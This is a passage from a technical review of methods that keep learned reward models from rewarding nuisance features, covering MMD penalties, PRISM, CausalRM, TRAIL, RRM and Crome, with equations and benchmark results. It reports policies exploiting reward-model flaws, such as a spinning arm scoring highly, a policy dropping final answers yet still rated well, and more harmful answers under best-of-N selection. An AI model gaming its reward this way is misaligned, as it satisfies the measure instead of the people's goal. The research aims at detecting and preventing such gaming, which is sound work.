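The experiment also doesn't show how augmentation affects a reward model. The predictor loss that Wang and colleagues give includes no image augmentation, and they don't report comparing predictors trained with and without it. Their augmented baseline is a policy, while *SURF* augments a learned reward but never changes the scene. Neither experiment shows how much longer a reward model trained with augmentation would stay accurate in a new kitchen than one trained without it.

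The harder problem for users is the case where the method made things worse. The new scene has no true reward to compare with, so real performance can fall unnoticed while the predicted reward rises. Wang and colleagues leave detecting such cases to future work.

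## Penalizing named attributes in language-model rewards

Augmentation is hard to apply to the text that chatbot reward models score, because halving the length of an answer also changes what it says, whereas brightening a photograph leaves everything else in it alone. However, chatbot developers know many of the nuisance features in advance. Length, formatting and agreement with the user recur in studies of reward-model bias, and they are easy to measure. A program can count the words in an answer, and a second language model can rate how much the answer flatters the user. Several research groups have concluded that developers should list the known biases, measure them in the training answers, and add a term to the loss that penalizes the reward model when its scores vary with them.

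Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that more data of the same kind does not remove such biases, and Moya and colleagues later made the same argument. A penalty needs no new preference labels and adds just one term to the usual training procedure.

### Comparing scores at different lengths

Wang and colleagues start from counterfactual invariance, a definition they take from work by Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) on text classifiers. Let Z be the nuisance feature, for example length, and let T(z) be the prompt and answer as they would have read if Z had been z. A reward is counterfactually invariant to Z if

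r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′.

This is the familiar requirement that the score stay the same when only the nuisance changes, applied to a feature that nobody can change by hand. It cannot be checked directly, because each answer exists at only one length. But if the reward ignores length, and length is unrelated to the parts of the answer that the reward does use, then short and long answers in ordinary data should receive the same distribution of scores.

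To enforce this, the training program sorts the answers into bins by length and collects the scores in each bin. It then measures how far apart the bins are with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. For scores a and a′ from one bin and b and b′ from another,

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2·E[k(a, b)],

where k is a similarity that is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If scores resemble others in their own bin more than they resemble scores in the other bin, the result is positive. With a suitable k, such as a bell curve, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The full loss is

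L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ] + λ · Σ over bins m, m′ of MMD(P_m, P_m′).

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, in which σ turns the score difference between the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l into a probability. P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer must supply the value of the nuisance feature for every training answer. Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 length bins with a batch size of 128. If the batch size counts pairs, each of 30 bins gets about nine answers on average, so the estimate of each distribution is rough.

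Two versions of the penalty were tested. The unconditional version compares all answers across bins. The conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred answers, and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

In the first test, they built 1,727 training examples around factual questions and added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected answer 20% of the time. They then trained a policy on each reward model, starting from Llama-3 8B, and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%. These figures measure the use of one fixed phrase, not sycophancy in general. The phrase was also true, because the user's guess in the paper's prompt template is the correct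 answer.

The length test used a public set of instructions and answers. Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies on conditionally penalized rewards with various settings and compared them with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward minus a length penalty. At equal length, the policies trained on conditionally penalized rewards won more comparisons with the starting model. The conditionally penalized reward models also ranked shorter answers higher as λ grew. They interpreted this as a shrinking length bias, although a strong enough penalty could also make a model prefer short answers.

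For discrimination, they used keyword lists to sort 35,567 conversations into 60 bins by age, gender and race. The test questions were about decisions such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant, and the scores measured how much the answers depended on the person described. The average dependence fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But when only a name suggested the person's gender, the conditional penalty raised the dependence on gender from 0.181 to 0.264. When age, race and gender were explicitly stated, both penalties raised the dependence on age from 0.007 to 0.018.

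In the last test, Wang and colleagues altered sets of restaurant, film and shoe reviews so that every positive review mentioned one concept, such as food, and then trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative. On the restaurant reviews, accuracy was between 59% and 79% without a penalty and at least 94% with either penalty. On the film reviews, the unconditional penalty raised average accuracy from about 74% to 88%, but the conditional penalty lowered it to about 59%, not far above guessing. The restaurant accuracy without a penalty seems low for a model of this size on such an easy task, so part of the gain may come from more stable training.

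The review test also shows that equal score distributions do not guarantee invariance. Suppose a reward ignores the reviewer's opinion and gives 1 point to the answer "positive" if the review mentions food, 1 point to "negative" if it doesn't, and 0 points otherwise. Each review then contributes one score of 1 and one of 0. If the bins record whether the review mentions food, both have the same score distribution, so the unconditional penalty is zero even though the reward depends entirely on the nuisance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal distributions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance. They rely on this condition to narrow the choice of reward functions, and whether it does so enough depends on the data.

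### PRISM

Wang and colleagues penalize one feature at a time in their tests. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, published in October 2025, aims to handle several features with one objective, called PRISM. For each feature j, the developer supplies a function Φ_j that measures it in an answer. The experiments measured response length, variety of vocabulary and sentiment, and used GPT-4o to rate sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10.

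PRISM changes the ordinary loss in two places. One change applies to each pair. It measures how similar the two answers are on the listed features:

K = Σ over j of α_j · exp( −(Φ_j(y_w) − Φ_j(y_l))² / ω_j² ).

The weights α_j add up to 1, and ω_j sets how big a difference in feature j must be to count as large. K is close to 1 if the two answers match on every listed feature and close to 0 if they differ widely on all of them. The loss for the pair becomes −log σ(Δ − λ₁K), where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. To reach the same loss, the model therefore needs a slightly wider margin between answers of similar length and tone than between answers that differ in these respects. This makes sense because annotators choosing between two equally long, equally flattering answers must be relying on something other than length or flattery.

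The effect is small, however. The extra margin multiplies a pair's influence on training by at most exp(λ₁), and PRISM never raises λ₁ above 0.1, so the most closely matched pairs gain at most about 10% in influence. The weights α_j are also learned. Because a larger K only raises the loss, training tends to move weight towards the features on which the answers differ most, which weakens the term further.

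The other change applies to a whole batch of answers. The program computes the correlation between the rewards and each listed feature across the batch, squares it, and adds the squares to the loss:

R = Σ over j of corr(r, Φ_j)².

This penalty targets the bias directly and probably accounts for most of the effect, but it detects only linear relationships. For example, a reward that favors medium-length answers over both short and long ones can have zero correlation with length, whereas the MMD penalty would detect the difference between the length bins.

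*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors* also supports PRISM with theory. It treats changes such as lengthening an answer as members of a group, like the mirror images in the averaging method, and proves a bound on the expected error. Like image crops, real text edits rarely form a group. The bound also covers only new data from the same source as the training data, so it does not show that the reward model would stay accurate if the correlation between length and quality changed.

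PRISM's reward model was built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on about 796,000 pairs from eight public preference sets. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs, it scored 87.8% on average, against 87.0% for the best competing method in the comparison. It was more accurate than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size on reasoning (93.1% against 86.4%) and hard chat questions (68.3% against 65.1%), but less accurate on ordinary chat (98.7% against 99.4%). On RM-Bench, which includes misleading differences in style, it averaged 71.0%, against 70.1% for the best of twelve other reward models. The paper gives no error bars, so leads of less than a point don't mean much.

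PRISM scored 46.9% on the hardest level of RM-Bench, where a method that removes shortcuts should do well. Guessing would give 50%, and five of the twelve other models did better than PRISM. In a separate analysis on the same benchmark, PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while the ordinary model's rewards correlated strongly with length. Removing these correlations therefore did not make the model good at the cases where style misleads. Policies trained on PRISM's rewards still won more often against GPT-4 than policies trained on three other reward models, and their answers were of moderate length.

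### What it costs to remove a correlation

PRISM's list of features that the reward should not correlate with oddly includes helpfulness. The method still works because its penalty is weak, but the example illustrates the main objection to penalizing named attributes, which is that some of them accompany quality. A thorough explanation takes more words than a careless one, so a penalty that removes everything correlated with length also removes some of the quality.

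A short calculation gives the size of the loss. Let q be the true quality of an answer and z its length, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation. Quality then splits into a part that goes with length and a remainder u, also with variance 1, that is uncorrelated with it:

q = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · u.

If a penalty forces the reward r to have zero correlation with z, only the remainder can contribute to its correlation with quality:

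corr(r, q) = √(1 − ρ²) · corr(r, u) ≤ √(1 − ρ²).

The ceiling is 0.92 for ρ = 0.4 and 0.71 for ρ = 0.7. If q and z are jointly normal, the best such reward ranks two random answers in the right order about 87% of the time when ρ = 0.4 and about 75% of the time when ρ = 0.7. More data cannot raise these ceilings, because they follow from the constraint.

The reward that reaches the ceiling is proportional to q − ρz, which is quality minus ρ times length. With ρ = 0.7, an answer gains as much from being one standard deviation shorter as from being 0.7 standard deviations better. Two equally good answers of different lengths receive different scores, so the reward is uncorrelated with length but not invariant to it. The perfectly invariant reward in this example is q, which the penalty rules out because q is correlated with length. A policy that optimizes q − ρz has a strong incentive to shorten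 its answers.

### Which independence to impose

Defenders of the approach can reply that the objection applies only if the developer imposes the wrong condition. Counterfactual invariance does not always imply that rewards are independent of the nuisance feature across the whole data set. Veitch and colleagues argued that the right condition depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

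Suppose annotators favor long answers, but quality and length are unrelated before anyone judges the answers. An invariant reward then has the same distribution at every length, so the unconditional penalty is correct. Here ρ is zero, and the ceiling in the calculation is 1. The conditional penalty would be a mistake, because a short answer has to be unusually good to be preferred despite the annotators' bias toward length. Among the preferred answers, the short ones are therefore better on average, and a reward that tracks quality should score them higher. Wang and colleagues draw a causal diagram of this kind, with an arrow from the nuisance feature to the label. It justifies their unconditional penalty but not their conditional one, which they add for practical reasons.

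In the sycophancy test, the label determined part of the text, rather than the reverse. The experimenters knew which answers were correct and added the phrase to 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Correctness and the phrase have a correlation of 0.6 in these data, so a reward uncorrelated with the phrase could have a correlation of at most 0.8 with correctness. Among the correct answers alone, however, the phrase appears at random, so a reward that ignores it has the same distribution whether or not the phrase is present. The conditional penalty is correct here, and it worked much better, at 19.8% against 62.6%.

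That is good support for the reply, but the reply does not cover every case. If length goes with quality because good explanations need space, the unconditional penalty is wrong, and the conditional penalty is better but still imperfect. A preference label records only which of two answers was better, not how good either one was. The preferred answers still range from passable to excellent, and the excellent ones are still longer. Separating length from quality in this case takes different data, such as answers rewritten without changing their content, or pairs with tie labels. The developer must also know why each listed feature correlates with the preference labels, because the same data set may contain features with different causes, such as a length bias that comes from the annotators and a stock phrase that comes from the process that generated the preferred answers.

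### Splitting the representation without naming attributes

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to relying on a list of named attributes, because developers cannot foresee every feature that a policy will exploit. Their reward model, CausalRM, needs no such list and is designed to separate relevant from irrelevant information inside the network.

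A language model first turns the prompt and answer into a long vector h. CausalRM maps h to two shorter vectors, z^c with 128 numbers for the causal part and z^nc with 512 numbers for the non-causal part. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in z^c only. Four further terms in the loss are meant to make the split come out right:

- A compression term charges z^c for the information it retains about h, so that it keeps only what helps to predict preferences.
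- A similar term keeps z^nc from growing without limit.
- A reconstruction term requires the two vectors together to reproduce h, so that information dropped from z^c has somewhere to go.
- An adversary, which is a small extra predictor, tries to guess the preferred answer from z^nc. During training the program reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the rest of the network, so the network learns to make the guess fail.

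The adversary removes everything that predicts the label from the non-causal vector z^nc. In biased data this includes length, but nothing in the loss specifically keeps length out of the causal vector z^c. Compression discourages z^c from holding information that doesn't help predict preferences, but it doesn't remove a length signal that does. In the toy-box case, where colour and size agree on every pair, no term in this loss would favour size over colour.

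Yang and colleagues prove that a learned representation can recover the causal part, up to a reversible relabelling. The proof assumes data from several environments in which the nuisance features vary enough, and a representation whose distribution is the same across them. The training loss has no term that compares environments, so the theorem shows that the separation is possible under these conditions but does not guarantee that this training achieves it.

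The experimental results are better than this analysis suggests. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tested them for length bias. They sorted the test set's preferred answers into bins by length and averaged the reward in each bin. The standard deviation across the bin averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, an earlier design with separate outputs for quality and length, even though length had been specified as the nuisance for both comparison models. Without the adversary, CausalRM's figure rose to 0.13. Because the preferred answers in these data are correct solutions and the rejected ones are wrong, the test holds quality roughly constant, as the conditional criterion requires. But it compares only averages, and two bins can have the same average reward even if length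 raises or lowers the reward of many individual answers in them.

They also repeated the stock-phrase test on dialogue data. They put a fixed opening in front of 80% of the preferred and 20% of the rejected answers in training, and 30% of both kinds in testing.

| Reward model | Maths, same source | Maths, new sources | Stock phrase, same source | Stock phrase, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
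| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

CausalRM has the highest accuracy on test pairs in every column. The group that designed CausalRM ran the comparison, and it is unclear how much effort went into tuning the MMD penalty, which needs a well-chosen λ. Still, a method given no list of attributes at least matched two methods that had one.

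A reward can also become too invariant and ignore things that matter. Yang and colleagues checked for this by changing only the final answer of a solution from correct to wrong. CausalRM lowered its score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model. When they changed the answer from wrong to correct, CausalRM raised its score in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the ordinary model. These edits test what a reward should track more directly than any comparison of averages does, and even the best model here gave the wrong response to about one edit in seven.

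Finally, they trained policies on the learned rewards. On problems from the training sources, the policy trained with CausalRM solved 74.0%, against 67.8% with the ordinary reward and 72.5% with GoalRM, a method that trains the reward model on a contrast between good and bad answers. On problems from new sources, the figures were 89.6%, 83.1% and 88.5%. A fourth reward model, InfoRM, uses compression without the split. It ranked test pairs almost as accurately as the ordinary model, but its policy solved only 48.0% of the problems from the training sources, below the 66.9% that the model solved before reinforcement learning. As training went on, the policy often stopped before the final answer or didn't put it in the required format, and the reward model kept giving its answers high scores. A developer who had listed length, flattery and formatting as attributes to penalize before training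 could easily have failed to list missing final answers.

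## Training on pairs that show what should not matter

A developer who cannot list the nuisance features may still be able to collect examples that differ in them. Two photographs of the same full cup, taken from opposite sides of a room, differ in viewpoint, lighting and background, and a reward model can be trained to give them the same score without anyone naming those differences. Several research groups therefore collect or construct items that differ only in what should not matter, and train the model to treat them alike.

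The toy-box case shows how much such items can do. Suppose a few of the comparisons show two boxes of equal size, one red and one blue, with a tie label. The usual loss for a tie, with d as the difference between the two scores, is

−½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ] ≈ log 2 + d²/8.

It is smallest when the scores are equal, and for small d it matches the consistency penalty for altered images, up to a constant. Adding tie pairs to Moya and colleagues' calculation, under the same assumptions, changes the weight on the nuisance feature to

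θₙ = (2/β) (μₙ − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ² + t),

where t is the number of tie pairs per ordinary pair, multiplied by the average squared difference in the nuisance feature within them. In the toy-box case, where the original formula breaks down, ρ is 1 and μₙ equals μ_c, so any positive t, however small, makes the weight on colour exactly zero.

A bias that comes from the annotators is harder to remove. If annotators prefer long answers, μₙ − ρμ_c stays positive and the ties only shrink the weight on length. When ρ is zero, t = 1 halves that weight and t = 9 cuts it to a tenth. The calculation also assumes that the tied items differ only in the nuisance feature, and such items are hard to obtain.

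### A demonstration filmed from another angle

A robot that learns from a video of another robot usually sees the task from a different camera position. A discriminator reward fails here, because the classifier can recognize the expert's recordings by the camera angle alone. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, split the classifier into three networks. A feature extractor F turns each image o into a list of numbers. A behaviour classifier R uses these numbers to judge whether the images show expert behaviour, and a domain classifier D uses them to guess which of the two environments an image comes from. The loss is

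L = CE( R(F(o_t), F(o_t+4)), expert or not ) + λ · CE( D(F(o_t)), which environment ),

where CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. All three networks minimize it, except that the program reverses the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before it reaches F, as CausalRM later did with its adversary. The feature extractor therefore learns features from which D cannot tell the environments apart. Researchers call this domain confusion. The behaviour classifier receives two images four steps apart because a single frame rarely shows whether the arm is making progress.

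The method needs recordings of both skilled and unskilled behaviour from the demonstrator's camera. If every recording from that camera showed an expert, the expert images and the images from that camera would initially be the same, so removing information about the camera would also remove information about skill. The unskilled recordings let the classifier learn that the camera angle does not indicate skill.

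Stadie and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: moving a point to a target, reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, and balancing a pendulum. In the first two, the teacher's and student's cameras were about 40 degrees apart and the target was a different colour for each. In the third, only the pendulum's colour changed. The policies learned all three tasks reasonably well, and the domain-confusion term was essential to strong performance in each. In the point task, the final reward fell roughly linearly as the angle between the cameras grew.

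Domain confusion can also erase information that the behaviour classifier needs, as it did when λ was large. The method failed on the pendulum when the camera angle changed. Stadie and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a target point, which left too little information in the invariant features. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023) describes several later methods that also learn viewpoint-invariant representations, including one by Shang and Ryoo that separates viewpoint from state with two autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it.

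### The same moment from two cameras

Domain confusion only makes two collections of images indistinguishable as wholes. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, matched individual images. Two people film the same action with their phones, one holding still and the other walking around. A network f turns each image into an embedding, a short list of numbers (32 in their robot experiments). Training uses triplets: an anchor image a, a positive image p taken at the same instant by the other phone, and a negative image n from a slightly different moment in the same recording. The network must satisfy

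‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + m < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²,

where m is a fixed margin. The anchor and the positive look different but show the same state of the world, while the anchor and the negative look alike but show different states. A network that encoded the background would place the anchor next to the wrong image. To satisfy the condition it has to encode what changed between the two moments, such as the level of liquid in a cup or the position of a hand.

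The rule treats whatever differs between the phones at one instant as a nuisance and whatever changes over time as relevant. This can be wrong, because a passer-by's shadow also changes over time, and encoding it would help the network satisfy the condition. The triplets never match a human hand with a robot gripper, so the loss does not require their embeddings to be similar. Sermanet and colleagues found, somewhat to their surprise, that the embeddings of different objects and bodies aligned anyway. They suspect that things with similar functions and appearances end up with similar embeddings.

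The embedding then supplies a reward. Let v be the embedding of one frame of a human demonstration and w the embedding of the robot's camera image at the same step. The reward is

R = −α‖w − v‖² − β·√(γ + ‖w − v‖²),

with positive constants α, β and γ. The squared term gives a strong signal when the robot is far from the demonstration, and the other term takes over for fine adjustment. With this reward, a real robot learned to pour after watching a single video of a person pouring, filmed from an arbitrary angle.

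A reward of this form also limits what a policy can gain from the model's errors. R is highest, at −β√γ, when the embeddings match exactly. A policy may find a bad state whose embedding matches the demonstration's, but no state can score above the demonstration itself. The reward that Tien and colleagues trained for Reacher had no such ceiling, and the spinning arm scored very highly. A drawback of the embedding-matching reward is that it compares the robot with the demonstrator frame by frame, so the robot has to keep the demonstrator's pace. XIRL, a 2021 method by Zakka and colleagues, uses the distance to an embedding of the goal instead, so the robot does not have to keep pace.

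### Why a discriminator turns to the background

Nuisance features cause trouble even when expert and robot share one camera and one workspace. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why with a simple account of training. At first the policy waves its arm about, and the classifier can recognize the expert by what matters, such as whether the block leaves the table. As the policy improves, its successful episodes look like the expert's, and the task-relevant features predict less and less. The classifier is still training to separate the two sets, so it turns to whatever other differences remain. The policy's reward is

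R(s) = −log(1 − D(s)),

where D(s) is the classifier's probability that image s comes from the expert. Once the classifier identifies the policy by a nuisance feature, D(s) stays low whatever the policy does, and the reward no longer guides it. The damage is greatest with features that the policy cannot control, such as the brightness of the room or the position of objects at the start of an episode.

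Their remedy, called TRAIL, adds images that should tell the classifier nothing. These constraining sets are frames from the expert and from the policy that only nuisance features could distinguish. Żołna and colleagues use the first ten frames of each episode, when neither has done anything yet. Write G for the usual objective,

G(s_E, s_A) = Σ [ log D(s_E) + log(1 − D(s_A)) ],

with s_E for expert images and s_A for the policy's images. The TRAIL classifier maximizes

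G(s_E, s_A) − 1[accuracy on ŝ_E, ŝ_A ≥ ½] · G(ŝ_E, ŝ_A),

where ŝ_E and ŝ_A are the constraining images and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the classifier is right about the early frames at least half the time, the same objective enters with its sign reversed, and training removes whatever the classifier was using. Below one half the extra term vanishes. Otherwise training would push the classifier towards mistaking each set for the other, which also requires it to recognize the nuisance feature.

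TRAIL also ends the policy's episodes early, once the classifier's score has exceeded that episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful frames rare in the policy's data, so the classifier can continue to associate success with the expert. The baseline was GAIL, the standard adversarial imitation method, with the same early stopping but no constraining sets.

The experiments used simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. TRAIL reached the demonstrators' level on all four main tasks, which were lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. GAIL with early stopping failed completely at insertion. A policy trained on the true reward, which was given only when the task was complete, solved only the lifting task.

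Two further experiments added nuisance features on purpose. In one, the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour from the policy's gripper. GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting, although its training images already had random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. TRAIL performed better than the demonstrators.

The other experiment put two extra blocks on the table. The ordinary classifier reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. To confirm this, the researchers started the policy's training episodes from those same positions, so that the positions no longer distinguished the expert from the policy, and GAIL with early stopping did much better. They also recorded 25 new demonstrations. The ordinary classifier gave the old demonstrations probabilities near 1 but the new ones probabilities below 0.5, classifying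 them as the policy's. TRAIL's classifier scored old and new demonstrations alike.

The next table gives the best average reward, out of a possible 200, in the first 12 hours of training, with and without random image alterations.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
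| Lifting with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

With extra blocks, neither augmentation nor constraining sets worked alone, but together they nearly reached the maximum. Changing the brightness or cropping the image cannot hide the positions of the extra blocks from a classifier that has to find the red block in the same image. TRAIL did not need augmentation for plain lifting.

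Żołna and colleagues report that features trained by Stadie and colleagues' method did not adequately prevent the problem in their setting. They got similar results when they built the constraining sets by running a random policy in both settings instead of taking early frames. Using 1 to 20 early frames worked well, but performance gradually worsened with more than 20, presumably because the added frames began to show task behaviour.

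The early frames expose only nuisance features that are visible from the start. A person steers the demonstrations by hand, and if their movements are smoother than the policy's, the first few frames may not show it. The researchers acknowledge that some tasks may not allow suitable constraining sets, but say that sets covering only some kinds of irrelevant features still help.

### Answers to other people's questions

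Chatbot answers have no early frames in which nothing has happened yet, so *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead places answers under the wrong prompts. Because an answer's quality depends on the prompt, a misplaced answer loses its quality but keeps its length, bold type and stock phrases.

Their procedure gives each prompt its own two answers and four more from two randomly chosen other prompts. These six answers form 15 pairs, labelled by three rules:

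- The original pair keeps its human label.
- In the eight pairs that match one of the prompt's own answers with a foreign one, the prompt's own answer wins, even if annotators had rejected it.
- The six pairs of two foreign answers get a tie label.

The researchers assume that a rejected answer is still acceptable for its own prompt, which is plausible because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt.

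In the original data, the preferred answer was longer in about 60% of pairs. When an answer to the prompt is paired with an answer to a different prompt, length doesn't predict the winner, because a long answer is as likely to lose as to win. Adding eight such pairs for each original pair lowers the share to about 51%. Liu and colleagues then took a random half of the new pairs and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. In these pairs, the model probably scored a long or well-formatted answer to a different prompt too high, so the filter favours counterexamples to the shortcut of rewarding length or formatting. In the resulting 2.4 million pairs, up from 700,000, the preferred answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones.

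They trained a reward model, built on Google's open model Gemma-2-9b-it, that reads both answers together and gives the probability that one is better. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Most of the gain came from hard chat questions (51.54% to 65.57%) and safety (78.54% to 83.90%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. They suspect that stylistic features matter less in mathematics and code, where answers are objectively right or wrong.

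They also optimized policies against the reward models, using either DPO on pairs the reward model had labelled or best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. AlpacaEval-2 measures how often a policy's answers beat GPT-4's, and its length-controlled version adjusts the win rate for answer length.

| Reward model | Optimization | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length (characters) |
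|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 8 | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| RRM without tie pairs | DPO | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

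With DPO, the length-controlled rate rose by 19 points but the plain rate by only 2. The policy mostly learned to be about as convincing in fewer words, which is an improvement if length is a nuisance. Nearly all of the benefit came from the pairs in which a relevant answer beats a foreign one, and almost none came from the tie pairs, the only ones labelled as showing what should not matter.

In another test, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred training answers. When they then added it to between 5% and 50% of the candidate answers at selection time, RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that RRM's technique of pairing answers with answers from other prompts was effective in its experiments.

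Liu and colleagues claim to prove that a model trained on these pairs no longer lets such features influence the preference. The proof takes too much for granted, as a simple counterexample shows. Let relevance be 1 for a prompt's own answer and 0 for a foreign one, and let the reward be

r = relevance × (5 + length).

Two foreign answers both score 0, so they tie. A prompt's own answer scores at least 5, so it beats any foreign one. This reward therefore agrees with every label that the procedure adds, yet it prefers the longer of any two relevant answers. Comparisons between relevant answers matter most during optimization, because a chatbot almost always answers the question it is asked. Only the original human labels cover these comparisons, and they favour longer answers. The shorter answers in the table suggest that the network did not fully learn such a conditional rule, perhaps because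 a rule that ignores length everywhere is simpler, but the added data do not prevent the network from learning it.

### Changing one quality at a time

Two answers to the same question that differ in one known respect would give more direct evidence about relevant answers. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), creates such pairs with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model names five qualities that matter for good answers, such as accuracy or completeness. It then rewrites each rejected answer to improve one quality and each preferred answer to worsen one, with instructions to change as little else as possible. Crome labels the better version in each pair as preferred.

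Crome teaches the reward model to be indifferent between two answers by attaching an unrelated question to the pair and labeling it a tie, much as RRM does. The pairs include both original answers and rewrites. Training adds the tie loss to the Bradley-Terry loss with equal weight. Crome needs a list of the qualities that matter but reportedly no list of nuisance features. The rewrites multiply the data about tenfold, and a filter like RRM's then cuts the training set to about 3.5 times the original 60,000 pairs.

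The three reward models in the next table read both answers together, as RRM's did, and share the same base model, Gemma-2-9B-IT. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training data. reWordBench modifies RewardBench with changes that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, typos and irrelevant code comments. Its data were not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark from the published description.

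| Reward model | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.55% | 81.22% | 59.97% |
| RRM | 75.20% | 82.54% | 64.68% |
| Crome | 74.02% | 87.84% | 72.71% |

Crome comes last by a small margin on held-out pairs, so a developer who checked only those results would have chosen a different model. Its lead over RRM on RewardBench comes mainly from safety (87.14% against 74.70%) and reasoning (94.39% against 87.27%). The differences are far larger than the variation across three training runs. However, Crome lost nearly as large a share of its RewardBench accuracy on the altered inputs as RRM did, 19.8% against 21.5% by the benchmark's averaging method. Its higher reWordBench score therefore comes more from higher accuracy overall than from being less affected by the alterations.

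Crome's advantage over RRM was smaller in other settings. It was 2.0 points on RewardBench for reward models that score each answer separately. On hard chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six combinations of base model and reward-model type. RRM's advantage over the ordinary model was only 1.3 points here, compared with 3.5 in the original paper. Its safety accuracy was also lower than the ordinary model's, whereas the original paper found it was higher. The two studies trained on different preference data, which may explain these differences.

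Crome's advantage also depends on which model writes its rewrites. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that Crome's strength comes from its causal method and not merely from the rewriting model's knowledge. The method does still help, but because the lead shrank by at least half, some of Crome's accuracy probably comes from Gemini's judgement, passed on through its rewrites.

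The only optimization against Crome was best-of-N selection. For the 2,985 prompts in RewardBench, each reward model chose among answers sampled from Gemma-2-9B-IT, and GPT-4 judged between the choices. With 4 candidates, Crome's choice beat RRM's in 28.0% of cases and lost in 14.1%, and GPT-4 declared the rest ties. With 32 candidates, Crome's choice won 45.5% and lost 22.0%. Crome's advantage over RRM, measured as the ratio of wins to losses, stayed near two to one as the number of candidates grew under this mild optimization pressure.

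On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, all three reward models selected harmful answers more often when they had more candidates to choose from. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model, from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM, and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. The increase was smallest with Crome, and the rate of refusing harmless requests was about the same with all three.

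### What else a rewrite changes

Crome's preference pairs isolate one attribute only if its rewrites change nothing else. Srivastava and colleagues publish one example in detail, a request for a table of two causes of global warming. The version with worse accuracy keeps the table but changes the facts, for example by claiming that greenhouse gases make the sky brighter. The version with worse clarity drops the sentence explaining that greenhouse gases trap heat, the example about cleared forests, and a clause about warming effects, so it is also less complete and noticeably shorter. Training on this pair gives the reward model another example in which the longer answer is better.

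This would happen often if improving an answer tends to add text and spoiling it tends to remove text. Citing work by Reber and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that language models frequently change attributes that nobody asked them to change, for example by making a text more formal. Their diagram of the method includes nuisance features that change along with the quality being edited, but their theorem in support of Crome assumes that no such features exist. With perfect edits, the theorem shows, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of nuisance features. This is a strong result for an ideal rewriter, but it doesn't cover the unrequested changes that language models make.

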